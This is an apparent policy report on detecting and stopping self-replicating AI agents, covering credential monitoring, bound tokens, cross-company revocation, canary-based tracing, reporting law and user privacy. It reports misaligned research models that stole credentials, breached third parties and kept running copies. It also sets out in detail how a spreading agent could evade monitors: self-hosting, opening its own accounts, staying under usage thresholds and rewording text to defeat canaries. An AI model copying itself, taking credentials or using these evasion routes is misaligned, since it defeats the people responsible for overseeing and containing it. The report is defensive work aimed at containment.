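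The list of known cases is probably incomplete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July incident the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found so far. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of other organizations about its models' behavior, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some of those cases involved exposed credentials, and OpenAI was still working backward through earlier months. It would be useful to know how many of these organizations had noticed anything before OpenAI contacted them.

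Even with full control of the computers, OpenAI took a while to find everything it wanted to shut down. By 23 July, staff reported that all workloads using this family of research models had stopped. Six days later, they found and shut down another version that had been running with little traffic.

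## Which kinds of spread would escape credential monitoring, and what narrows the gap?

The agents in the July incident used strangers' credentials, and they called models that OpenAI itself was running. Both facts left records that somebody could have acted on. A spreading agent could leave far fewer, and there are four main blind spots:

| Blind spot | Signal that weakens | Record that remains | Main cost to the agent |
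| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It runs a self-hosted model | Requests to an API provider | Rented machines, payments, logins to other systems | Capability |
| It opened and paid for its own accounts | A stranger using a victim's credential | Sign-ups, payments, links between accounts | Money |
| Its use stays within the normal range | Volume, concurrency and growth on any one credential | Totals across linked credentials | Speed |
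| Its requests come from ordinary places | New networks, countries and clients | The agent's entry into those places, and what it does there | Dependence on other people's machines |

### A self-hosted model

The most serious gap in credential monitoring is a copy that needs nothing from outside its own machine, as was the case for a finished copy in Air and colleagues' tests, because the API provider then has no records of its activity. If the agent rents the machine, the cloud platform still has records of the account, the payment and the command that started the server. If the agent broke into the machine, there may be a record of the login.

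In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI discuss how a cloud platform could use such records to check who its customers are, look for dangerous content, or watch for unusual patterns of computing. They see problems with all three. Critics consider customer checks incompatible with privacy rules, inspecting the work of customers who rent bare hardware might require new technology, and misuse may not need enough computing to stand out. Goemans and colleagues find combined signals more promising, such as a content warning together with a spike in computing. They were writing about misuse in general, and a spreading agent could be harder to spot because one copy on one rented chip looks like any other small customer.

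Self-hosting costs the agent little money. The larger Qwen model needs two H100 chips, which rent for about $5–8 an hour, or $120–192 a day. The smaller ones cost less than the $75 a day that Bollinger and colleagues estimated for a busy agent on a hosted model. The agent mainly gives up capability, because the best hosted model in Air and colleagues' tests succeeded much more often than any open-weight one. It also needs suitable chips, which few servers on the open internet have.

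Both costs are falling. Air and colleagues tested two Qwen models of the same size, one generation apart, on the same type of chip. Excluding refusals, the older model gained administrator control of the target in 9 of 25 runs and the newer one in 25 of 31. The older model produced no working copies and the newer one produced four. With so few runs, the difference in copies could be due to chance, but the increase in administrator control almost certainly isn't.

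Small models can also make up for some of their weakness by reasoning for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with only 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by doing this. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Both examples are from 2025. An agent that relies on this method works more slowly, because generating twice as much text on the same chip takes about twice as long. It could rent more chips to make up the time, but that would leave more records at the cloud platform.

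The hardware determines who has the remaining records. An agent that needs a data-center chip has to run where a cloud platform or a security team may be watching. One that fits on a gaming computer, as Air and colleagues' smaller models probably would, could run in someone's home, where nobody reviews the logins.

Heavy GPU use and scanning for new targets would still leave traces. But the agents in these tests moved their files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so a detection rule written for one copy could easily miss another.

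### Accounts the agent opened itself

An agent that uses its own accounts hasn't stolen anyone's credentials, so no owner will notice a strange bill. Checks for use from a new network don't help either if the account has only ever had one user. The service still has records of the sign-up, the payments and every request, and it can link accounts that share a card or an unusual task. Anthropic used links like these to find many of the fraudulent accounts involved in distillation.

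An agent that hides by using its own accounts has to pay for them itself. In the earlier example of an agent that doubled every 12 hours on stolen keys, the victims paid about $55,000 before it reached 1,024 copies. Suppose instead that each copy earns $100 a day and spends $75 on model access. It needs three days to save the first day's costs of another copy, so the number of copies doubles only every three days. An agent that starts with plenty of money would not have this limit, at least for a while.

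### Use that stays within the normal range

An agent can also escape notice by sharing a credential with its usual user and adding little to the key's total usage, which is easiest on the busiest keys. If a detector allows a 20% rise in sessions, a key that averages 600 sessions has room for 120 copies of the agent, while one that averages six has room for only one. A provider could reasonably ask its largest customers to divide their traffic among many keys, so that each key has less room for extra sessions.

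An agent whose keys each support only about one copy would need about 1,000 keys to run 1,000 copies, and each key adds a chance of getting caught. If each key had a 1% chance of leading to an investigation, independent of the others, an agent with 100 keys would avoid investigation 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 keys almost never would. This estimate is too optimistic about detection, because a detector that misses one quiet copy will probably miss the next for the same reason. But it shows why a company should count activity across linked credentials as well as on each one.

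Staying inconspicuous also slows an agent's spread. The agent in the earlier example that grew by 50% a week never triggered an alert for a doubling of weekly use, but it would need about 17 weeks to go from one copy to 1,024, compared with five days for an agent that doubled every 12 hours.

### Ordinary-looking origins

Checking which network or country a credential is used from reveals little if the agent works from the machine that normally uses the credential, or from a network that many legitimate customers share. In the mass credential theft that Google described, the traffic came from the victim's own addresses.

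There may still be a record of how the agent got into that machine. Its actions are also recorded, and it is abnormal for a reporting tool to create administrators, even from a familiar address. The agent also comes to depend on machines whose owners can switch them off, repair them or install security software. The machines can support only so many copies, and if a hundred copies work from one familiar address, concurrency at that address rises.

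### What slower growth gives defenders

In the earlier lead-time calculation, the alarm went off at 16 credentials and containment failed at 1,024, six doublings later. The lead time is therefore always six times the doubling time:

| What slows the agent | Doubling time | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12 hours | 3 days |
| Reasoning for twice as long at every step | Up to 24 hours | Up to 6 days |
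| Saving up for each new copy | 3 days | 18 days |
| Growing by only 50% a week | 12 days | 10 weeks |

Concealment will probably delay the alarm as well. But even if the slowest agent in the table went unnoticed until it had 256 credentials, the company would have 24 days left, eight times as long as with the fast agent.

A slow agent also faces more routine events, any of which could end its access or prompt someone to check. Over 17 weeks, the owner of a stolen key gets about four monthly bills, and a key with a 30-day limit expires at least three times.

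The extra time helps only if someone is looking. Mandiant's median time to detect espionage or a North Korean IT worker is 122 days, also about 17 weeks, so careful intruders often stay hidden that long. The calculation does not apply to a self-hosted agent on an unknown machine, because containment has already failed by then. In that case, slower growth only reduces the number of copies to find.

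### Credentials that are harder to steal

The main way to narrow these gaps is to improve the credentials themselves, and there is a lot of room to do so. Ganesan cites a 2025 analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, the programs that connect models to tools. It found that 88% require credentials, 53% use API keys or personal tokens that stay the same until somebody replaces them, and only 8.5% use OAuth. These shares may have changed since then.

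Even credentials that expire can last too long. OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group of identity specialists, describes companies that store tokens that last four months for their agents. The group recommends tokens that last only minutes for most agent work. It also complained in March that most model services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required API keys for direct access. Anthropic now also offers one-hour tokens.

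Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a copied token. A token copied at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. Each new copy of the agent took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests, so a five-minute token would expire before the new agent could use it.

Short token lifetimes also make it easier to cut an agent off. If a company disables a service account but existing tokens keep working until they expire, an agent whose copies double every two hours can grow by 41% on one-hour tokens, but only by 3% on five-minute tokens. The identity system also gets more records, because a copy that renews its own five-minute token has to do so 288 times a day. But if the agent has also copied the credential used to request new tokens, it can keep renewing them until somebody revokes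 that credential.

**Bound credentials** deal with this problem by tying a token to a secret that stays on one device:

1. The device creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key, preferably in a chip that never releases it, and sends the public key to the identity system.
2. The identity system issues a token that names the public key.
3. For each request, the device uses the private key to sign a fresh statement of what it is asking for and when.
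4. The service checks the signature against the public key named in the token, and refuses the request if they don't match.

Someone who copies the token to another machine can't produce the signature, so the copied token won't work. The service can also log the failed attempt, which shows that the token has leaked and where somebody tried to use it, somewhat as a decoy credential would.

This signal's usefulness depends on how often legitimate software fails in the same way, for example after a developer restores a token from a backup without its key. In the example of the provider with 10 million credentials, 100 of them held by spreading agents, half of those 100 might produce a failed attempt. If one harmless credential in a million also does, 83% of the alerts are true. If one in 10,000 does, fewer than 5% of the alerts are true. Nobody has published a measured rate for agents. An agent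 that recognizes a bound token may also never try to use it elsewhere. The company then gets no warning, but the token is still safe.

**A separate identity for each agent** makes it easier to count them. The OpenID group points out that rate limits and anomaly detection assume each credential belongs to one actor with consistent behavior, and that agents using people's credentials break this assumption. With separate identities, the process could work like this:

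1. The identity system gives each new agent its own identifier and records who asked for it.
2. Every token names the agent and the person or company it works for.
3. An agent that starts a helper has to request a new identity for it, with the same permissions or fewer.
4. Each service logs the agent's identifier with every request.

Suppose "report-writer" is split into five agents, each with its own identity. If 400 sessions appear one night, the company can check whether the identity system issued 395 new identities, and to whom. An approved job would trace back to a person's request. If a runaway agent had started its own helpers, it would be listed as their parent. If copies had shared an old identity, there would be too many sessions for five agents.

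This works only if each identity belongs to one running copy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports from a November standards meeting that OAuth's developers have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. If the identifier names only the software, 40 copies look like one agent.

### The Agent Authenticator

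Ganesan's November 2026 design, the Agent Authenticator, combines these ideas. It borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with a key held in secure hardware instead of a password. An agent can't use an ordinary passkey by itself because a person has to approve every login. Ganesan identifies four classes of failure in five recent incidents, and the design has an answer to each:

| Failure | What goes wrong | The design's answer |
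| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambient bearer secrets | Any program on the machine can read the credential and use it anywhere | A separate key for each service, which never leaves secure hardware |
| Controls inside the agent | Text that misleads the agent can also defeat its safeguards | A separate program checks each request before signing it |
| Over-broad scope | The credential allows more than the task needs, for too long | A signed mandate lists the permitted services and actions, and expires |
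| Missing attribution | The service can't tell the agent from its user | Every signature leads back to one agent and the person who approved it |

To set up an agent, a person signs the mandate with their own passkey. When the agent requests an action, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs it if it complies. For riskier actions, such as publishing software, it first prompts the person to approve that specific action, for example on their phone. The service then issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key. The agent can pass work to another agent only if the mandate allows it, and the second agent can never have broader permissions than the first.

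The most relevant part for detecting spread is a counter that goes up with every signature. Suppose somebody clones a key when its counter is at 50. The original's next signature is number 51, and later the clone also produces a signature numbered 51. Because the number has not increased, the service treats the repeat as a sign of cloning and revokes the credential. The service can't tell which of the two is the clone, but revocation stops both. Since nobody should be able to copy a key out of secure hardware, the counter is probably most useful for keys stored in ordinary software. Requests that arrive out of order might also trigger a revocation.

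One of the five incidents, the Shai-Hulud worm, involved self-replication. It spread in 2025 and 2026 by stealing software developers' publishing tokens and using them to insert itself into packages the developers maintained. Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked it, because the stolen credentials would not have worked on other machines and each publication would have needed a person's approval. This is a judgment based on incident reports. Nobody has built a full version of the authenticator, so nobody has measured how well it works or how many approvals people would tolerate.

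### How far the standards have got

Technology Policy Institute (2026) finds that companies such as Okta and Cloudflare converged on unique identities, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed in their responses to a NIST request for information on agent security. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, makes similar recommendations and notes that the basic tools for short-lived, bound tokens already exist.

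NIST's own project is at an early stage. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, shows that the NIST center in charge has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more. It has yet to draft a description of the project. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

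The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a more concrete text. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) would require each agent to have exactly one identifier and credentials that expire, and would bar the language model itself from accessing those credentials. The draft calls static API keys "an antipattern", but it leaves hardware protection for keys optional and still allows some short-lived tokens that work for whoever holds them. Its authors include employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The draft's status page showed in September that an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own, which is still some way from a finished standard. A separate IETF group is developing a way for automated programs to prove their identity to websites, according to Flanagan's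 *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*.

The OpenID Foundation approved two working-group drafts in June. One lets a service defer an agent's request and specify what approval it needs, and the other helps services check permission before an agent uses a tool (OpenID Foundation, 2026). Both concern what an agent may do, so they could reduce the damage a runaway agent causes but won't reveal how many copies of it exist.

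### What better credentials cannot fix

An agent that controls the device that stores a credential can use the credential without stealing it. It can have the device sign its requests, and the service will accept them. Ganesan's authenticator checks which program requested the signature, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. The paper's threat model excludes such attackers, yet the agents in both replication experiments often gained those rights.

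Binding the key to the device would still limit such an agent. Its copies on other machines would have to send their requests through the captured device, because the key can't leave it. Their activity would all come from one device under one identity, and revoking that key would cut off every copy that depended on it. Anyone with administrator access can stop the authenticator, but this would leave a gap in its signed record of actions. A company that treated such a gap as an alert could notice the takeover even if the agent deleted everything else.

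Better credentials help even less against an agent that obtains its own. If it opens an account and registers a key, the signature is valid and the counter increases normally. An identity system can confirm which agent is calling, but not whether anyone wants that agent to exist. A service could require a named person to approve each agent, as Ganesan proposes, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading. NIST adds that consumer services may struggle to tell an agent from a person. The service would have to rely instead on payments, links between accounts and the growth of the whole group.

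An agent that breaks in through a software flaw and runs its own model may never have to present a credential, so neither better credentials nor better records of their use would reveal it.

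## How does one company's alert become a stop across several?

Even when a spreading agent uses credentials, the company that notices it can usually cancel only the ones it issued. Suppose an agent's credentials are spread evenly across three companies and their number doubles every 12 hours. If one company cancels its whole share, the agent loses a third of its credentials and makes up the loss in about seven hours. If two companies cancel theirs, it needs about 19 hours. The agent stops only if the third company acts too, and that company may have seen nothing unusual.

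### From alert to stop

A company that receives an alert has five jobs:

1. Triage: decide whether the alert deserves immediate action.
2. Find the account, and the customer responsible for it.
3. Revoke the credential.
4. Find the agent's other copies, and any credentials it obtained with the first one.
5. Warn the other companies whose services the agent is using.

If each job takes two hours and staff do them in this order, the response takes 10 hours. An agent that doubles every two hours would go from 16 credentials to 512 in that time, leaving two hours before the assumed point of failure at 1,024. Sending the warning straight after the second job would give the other companies four more hours and reach them when the agent is a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. But an earlier warning is more likely to be wrong, and a false alarm could get a harmless customer cut off at several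 companies at once.

Preparation can shorten every step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advises companies to rehearse their procedures and get to know outside contacts before an incident. The Forum is a non-profit that several large AI developers set up in 2023.

### Why cancelling one key may not be enough

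Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the identity system that issued it. Unless such a service is notified that a token has been cancelled, it accepts the token until it expires. API Evangelist's *Shared Signals Framework* gives the example of a user who loses their job 40 minutes after getting a one-hour token, which then works for another 20 minutes. Other services check a credential only when a session starts, so a remote login can stay open after its key has been removed.

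Credentials that the agent created are a bigger problem because they may not expire at all. Here is an invented example:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The agent uses stolen key A to create key B |
| 10:10 | It uses key B to create a new user with key C |
| 10:50 | It uses key A to get a one-hour token |
| 11:00 | The company cancels key A |

The token may work until 11:50, and keys B and C work until somebody finds and cancels them. If the company cancels C first, the agent can use B to make a replacement. So it is safer to block the whole account from creating credentials, and then search the log for everything A created, everything those credentials created, and so on until nothing new turns up.

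This search misses credentials that the agent read rather than created. If key A could open a store of passwords, the company has to assume the agent has all of them, and many will belong to other companies' services. If the agent has stolen a signing key, as in the July incident, the company has to replace that key, which also cancels every legitimate credential it signed.

An agent can recover if even one of its credentials is missed. If a company cancels 15 of an agent's 16 credentials, the agent is back to 16 after four doublings, which takes eight hours if the number doubles every two hours.

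### Channels for warning other companies

The fastest channel covers keys published by accident. A company that issues keys registers their format with GitHub. GitHub then searches public code for matching keys and reports any it finds to the issuer. Cloudsmith, for example, gives its keys a unique prefix so that GitHub can recognize them (Cloudsmith, *Supply Chain Security*). GitHub had worked with 36 issuers since 2018 when it added OpenAI, which automatically disables reported keys, and the whole process took "just a few seconds" (GitHub, 2021). Anthropic joined in August 2024 and also revokes reported keys (GitHub, 2024).

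Not every issuer goes that far. According to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026), the email company Resend may revoke a key or just notify the customer's administrators. Response times also vary. AWS took hours to restrict the keys that Codatus planted. This channel doesn't cover keys that an agent steals from a private server, or keys in public files on other websites, like the 14 Hugging Face tokens in the July incident.

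**Shared Signals.** A second channel lets one service notify another that a credential or session is no longer safe. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final standards for these notifications. The Shared Signals Framework defines how a transmitter sends security events to a receiver. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions and devices, and RISC covers compromised accounts and credentials. With CAEP, the identity system in API Evangelist's example could signal the service to end the session at minute forty.

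CAEP can apply to software as well as people. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes it as a way to limit access for "human or robotic users, devices, sessions and applications". But the receiver of a message that a session has ended can't tell from it that an agent is copying itself, or what to look for elsewhere. An extension for agents was still under discussion in September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Call notes* (2025).

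OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that software makers have tested the final standards with one another. The tests show that working products exist, but not how many companies have connected them. A more detailed profile, meant to help different products work together, needed changes in September 2026. OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) says the revised text must then go through a 75-day review. The main limit on using these standards to stop spreading agents is that the transmitter and receiver must set up their connection in advance, but an agent can turn up at a company with no connection to the one that noticed it.

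**Sharing among AI developers.** Frontier Model Forum members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum has tried this out among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its *Progress Update* confirms that members have shared all three kinds of information. The agreement comes closest to covering agents that spread, because its examples include "model autonomy" as well as technical clues for recognizing an attacker.

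Neither the update nor the Forum's later brief gives an example of members using the channel to stop an attack in progress. The brief describes information sharing as continuous and preventive, and treats real-time response as a separate activity. Members may use what they learn to improve their detectors and prepare response plans. This could help a provider recognize the next spreading agent, but it is less useful for cancelling the keys of one that is already spreading.

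A more operational precedent came in April 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. The same companies could presumably share the networks, payment details and client fingerprints linked to a spreading agent, if they can agree on how to protect the privacy of other people in those records.

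| Channel | What it carries | In use? | Warnings specific to agents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub's secret scanning | Keys exposed in public code | Yes | No |
| Shared Signals standards | Ended sessions, changed credentials, compromised accounts | Tested between products | Under discussion in September 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Yes, among six companies | Partly, as research on model autonomy |

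Many of the companies an agent would use are outside the Forum, including Hugging Face, Modal and most companies that rent out servers. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the cloud platforms and API vendors that can see the traces are mostly not the organizations watching for AI safety risks, and therefore call for formal data-sharing arrangements between the two groups.

### Tracing an agent back to its account

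All of these channels work best when the company sending the warning knows which credential or account is involved. A victim often doesn't. It sees an agent's messages or attacks, while the records that identify the account are at whichever company runs the model. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two by planting a signal, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read:

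1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority puts a canary in the agent's path, for example in a reply to its message or in a file on a server it is attacking.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the canary and sets a narrow time window around that moment.
3. It sends the canary and the window to every model vendor that takes part, since it doesn't know which one the agent uses.
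4. Each vendor searches the text that its models received during the window. It can then suspend a matching account itself, or pass a ranked list of matches to the authority for investigation.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as an invented reference code. The agent's harness sends the code to the model with the rest of the text, so it ends up in the vendor's log. The researchers planted such codes in conversations and in websites built for hacking exercises, and the search recovered every one when nobody filtered the text. A random code is also very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session.

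The code still has to reach the model, and a harness may first strip a web page down to its main text or summarize it. In one test, a filter removed anything that looked like a tracking code before a hacking agent saw the page. Codes in filenames still reached the model 90% of the time, but codes in the page's hidden metadata did so only 24% of the time. The filter also cut the share of exercises the agent solved from 46% to 27%, and a filter designed with knowledge of the canaries cut it to 9%.

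An operator who wants to avoid being traced can reword all incoming text, which destroys the code. For this case, Chocron and colleagues use canaries based on properties that are harder to remove by rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. Each property is common, so the authority secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

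With five planted properties, the results were:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked text wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

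In the targeted attack, the operator knew the full list of properties and rewrote each one it found. This worked well in conversations because a short message expresses each property only once or twice, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. However, in a test with nine planted properties, rewriting made the messages about twice as long and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers.

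An operator who rewrites less has to guess which properties matter. The conversation list had 30 properties, and the operator would have to suppress 28 of them to be certain of avoiding a match. Suppressing ten at random would work only about 19% of the time. The operator could instead discard any text that contains enough listed properties to match, but that would also remove a lot of ordinary text. At stricter settings than those in the table, it removed 84% of unmarked conversations and 46% of unmarked web pages.

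The base-rate problem applies here too. If 100,000 conversations are active during the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% gives about 1,500 false matches for a single real one. The strictest conversation setting the researchers highlight, which requires six of nine properties, would give about 200 false matches and find the right session 79% of the time.

Repeating the test should help a lot. If the authority planted a new random set of properties three times, and errors were independent, fewer than one harmless conversation would be expected to match all three times, while the right conversation would match all three about 90% of the time. Errors won't be fully independent, because some conversations naturally contain many of the properties. Each repetition also gives the agent more time.

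Other limitations also make the figures provisional. The conversations were synthetic, the hacking agent used a small model on 15 custom exercises, and the false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The protocol works only if the agent uses a hosted model. The vendor must also keep the text sent to its models, at least briefly, and be willing to search it, so usage records alone would not be enough. The authority then has to predict where the agent will look next.

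The simple codes may be good enough for a runaway agent, because its owner has no reason to filter them out. Several copies might also read the same planted file. A search could then reveal accounts at different vendors that share no network or payment card, which would help with the linking problem that any one company faces. Chocron and colleagues tested only single sessions, so this is still a guess.

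They present the Hugging Face attack as an example of the gap they want to close, because the two companies connected their investigations only after matching stolen credentials on 20 July. A planted filename might have revealed the connection earlier, but only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its own experiments as well as its customers' accounts.

### What the law requires, and how fast

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require it within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). SB 53 shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

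Suppose the clock starts when a company has linked 16 credentials, and nobody stops the agent. By the time the report is due, the agent would have this many:

| Doubling time | After 72 hours | After 15 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | Over 1,024 (containment failed after 12 hours) | Over 1,024 |
| 12 hours | 1,024 | Over 1,024 |
| 3 days | 32 | 512 |
| 12 days | 19 | 38 |

If a report arrived at the deadline, only the slower agents could still be contained. The reporting period may also start late. California sued OpenAI in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the July attack lasted about two and a half days, less than 72 hours. It adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI's published timeline,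 however, states that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation. Either way, the attack was over before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

Shorter deadlines would not fix this by themselves. Incident reports normally go from a company to a government body, which may be unable to cancel a key at another company. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief that very short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, and that a duty to report doesn't create the ability to respond. It also recommends keeping near-misses and early signals in voluntary channels, so that companies don't stop sharing them for fear of triggering legal duties. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow rules, but its point about early signals is fair. An alert about 16 unusual credentials may not meet anyone's definition of an incident.

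A weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company decides what to disclose. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" even from investigators with subpoenas. No court has tested that claim yet.

Cloud platforms could make revocation more effective if they knew who was behind each account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 US presidential order that called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud platforms. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for one platform, but a customer that one platform turns away can divide its work among several others. Platforms already keep detailed billing records, but nobody combines them across companies.

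The US chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 brings back some checking for a different purpose. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, says the rule should stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using American chips remotely through data centers in third countries. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers.

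According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new license requirement for data centers applies only when the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, enough to run about 380 copies of the larger Qwen agent in Air and colleagues' tests. An agent renting one or two chips under an invented name would be far below it. The required checks also concern who owns a customer, so they might not reveal that an agent had opened the account.

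## What would the monitoring reveal about ordinary users, and can that be limited?

Almost everyone whose records a detector searches is harmless. The provider in the earlier example, with 10 million credentials, would search the records of about 100,000 harmless credentials for each one held by a spreading agent. Usage records can reveal a lot about the people and businesses that hold these credentials, even if nobody reads their prompts.

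### What the records disclose without any content

Suppose a small law firm uses a hosted model and each lawyer has a key. The network addresses show which town the firm is in and who works from home. The times show when each lawyer starts and stops, and a key that is unused every week from Friday evening to Saturday evening may hint at its owner's religion. The client and model fields show which suppliers the firm uses. The volume shows roughly how much work the firm has. A rival with access to the records could notice a round of layoffs or guess at a merger from two weeks of late-night use.

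Telephone records, like credential logs, can reveal private facts without including the content of any communication. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell studied records of volunteers' calls and texts without their content. They inferred that one volunteer had a heart arrhythmia from the numbers that person called. A model provider's log reveals less of this kind of information because every request goes to the same company. An identity system's log is more like a telephone record because it covers sign-ins to many services.

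Linking accounts exposes users further. A journalist might keep one account for everyday work and another, under a different name, for a sensitive investigation. If she opens both from the same hotel network, a detector designed to link accounts by unusual shared features may connect them.

A few ordinary features are often enough to single somebody out. Suppose one account in 10,000 comes from a journalist's town, one in 100 uses the same client as the journalist, and one in ten is, like the journalist's, active mostly at night. If these features are independent, about one account in 10 million will match all three. Pooling records across companies supplies more features, and a single break-in or court order could then expose all the records.

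Monitoring places a greater burden on people who hide their location for good reasons. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) acknowledges that websites are more likely to block people who use VPNs. Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026) adds that sites most often challenge people who share an IP address, above all users of the Tor network, which hides its users' locations. A dissident or someone hiding from a violent partner may appear on a new network every day, much as a stolen key would.

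Employees have less say than customers, because the employer usually holds the contract and receives the records. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an activity feed for organizations that goes back six years. By default, the company also stores transcripts of some sessions on employees' own machines for six years. An employer that turned on monitoring to catch runaway agents could use the same records to check when its staff were working.

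### Four choices that set the cost

| Choice | Lower exposure | Higher exposure | What the lower setting costs a detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fields collected | Network operator and hourly totals | Exact address, client and time of every request | Links between accounts on one machine |
| Retention time | 30 days | Several years | The origin of a slow agent |
| Who may search | An automated system and a few reviewers | Any analyst, or other companies | Speed of investigation |
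| What an alert permits | A short pause or a message to the owner | Reading prompts or reporting the customer | Certainty about what happened |

**Retention** can be fairly short and still allow detection. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. An agent that doubles every 12 hours would go from one credential to 1,024 in five days. One that grows by 50% a week would need about 17 weeks, but 30 days of logs would still show almost sixfold growth. The provider would lose the records of how the slow agent got its first credentials. It could keep weekly totals for longer, which reveal much less than the time of every request.

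Limiting access to user data depends partly on whether a company records its own searches. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. The tracing method of Chocron and colleagues similarly limits what outside requests reveal, because the requesting authority never sees unrelated sessions.

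**What a company may do after an alert** matters most when alerts are imprecise. In the earlier example, a company that read the prompts behind every alert would read those of about 111 harmless credentials for each bad one. If it did a second check before reading any prompts, that number would fall to about three. Goemans and colleagues suggest retaining and inspecting specific logs only when a high-precision signal indicates misuse.

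A provider can also count suspicious activity without showing analysts any names. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes this for a different threat, the theft of a model's weights. The provider uses a secret key to turn each user or API key into a pseudonym, counts suspicious activity under that pseudonym, and looks more closely only if the count passes a threshold. The pseudonyms change after each time window, so if they changed weekly, an analyst couldn't follow an agent's growth from one week to the next. The provider could still work out who was behind a pseudonym as long as it kept the secret key, so this mainly protects customers from curious staff.

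### What the law permits

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Breyer* (2016) that a changing network address can count as personal data if the company holding it can legally find out who used it. Usage records for a service account that runs a company's overnight jobs may fall outside the GDPR, but records for a key that only one developer uses are probably covered.

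A company doesn't necessarily need consent to monitor its logs. The GDPR allows it to process personal data for a legitimate interest if the processing is necessary and people's interests don't outweigh it. Under Recital 49, part of the law's explanatory text, network security is such an interest, but only as far as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The company must tell people how it uses their data, collect only what it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. People can object to the processing. The law also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, which might include cutting off somebody's account.

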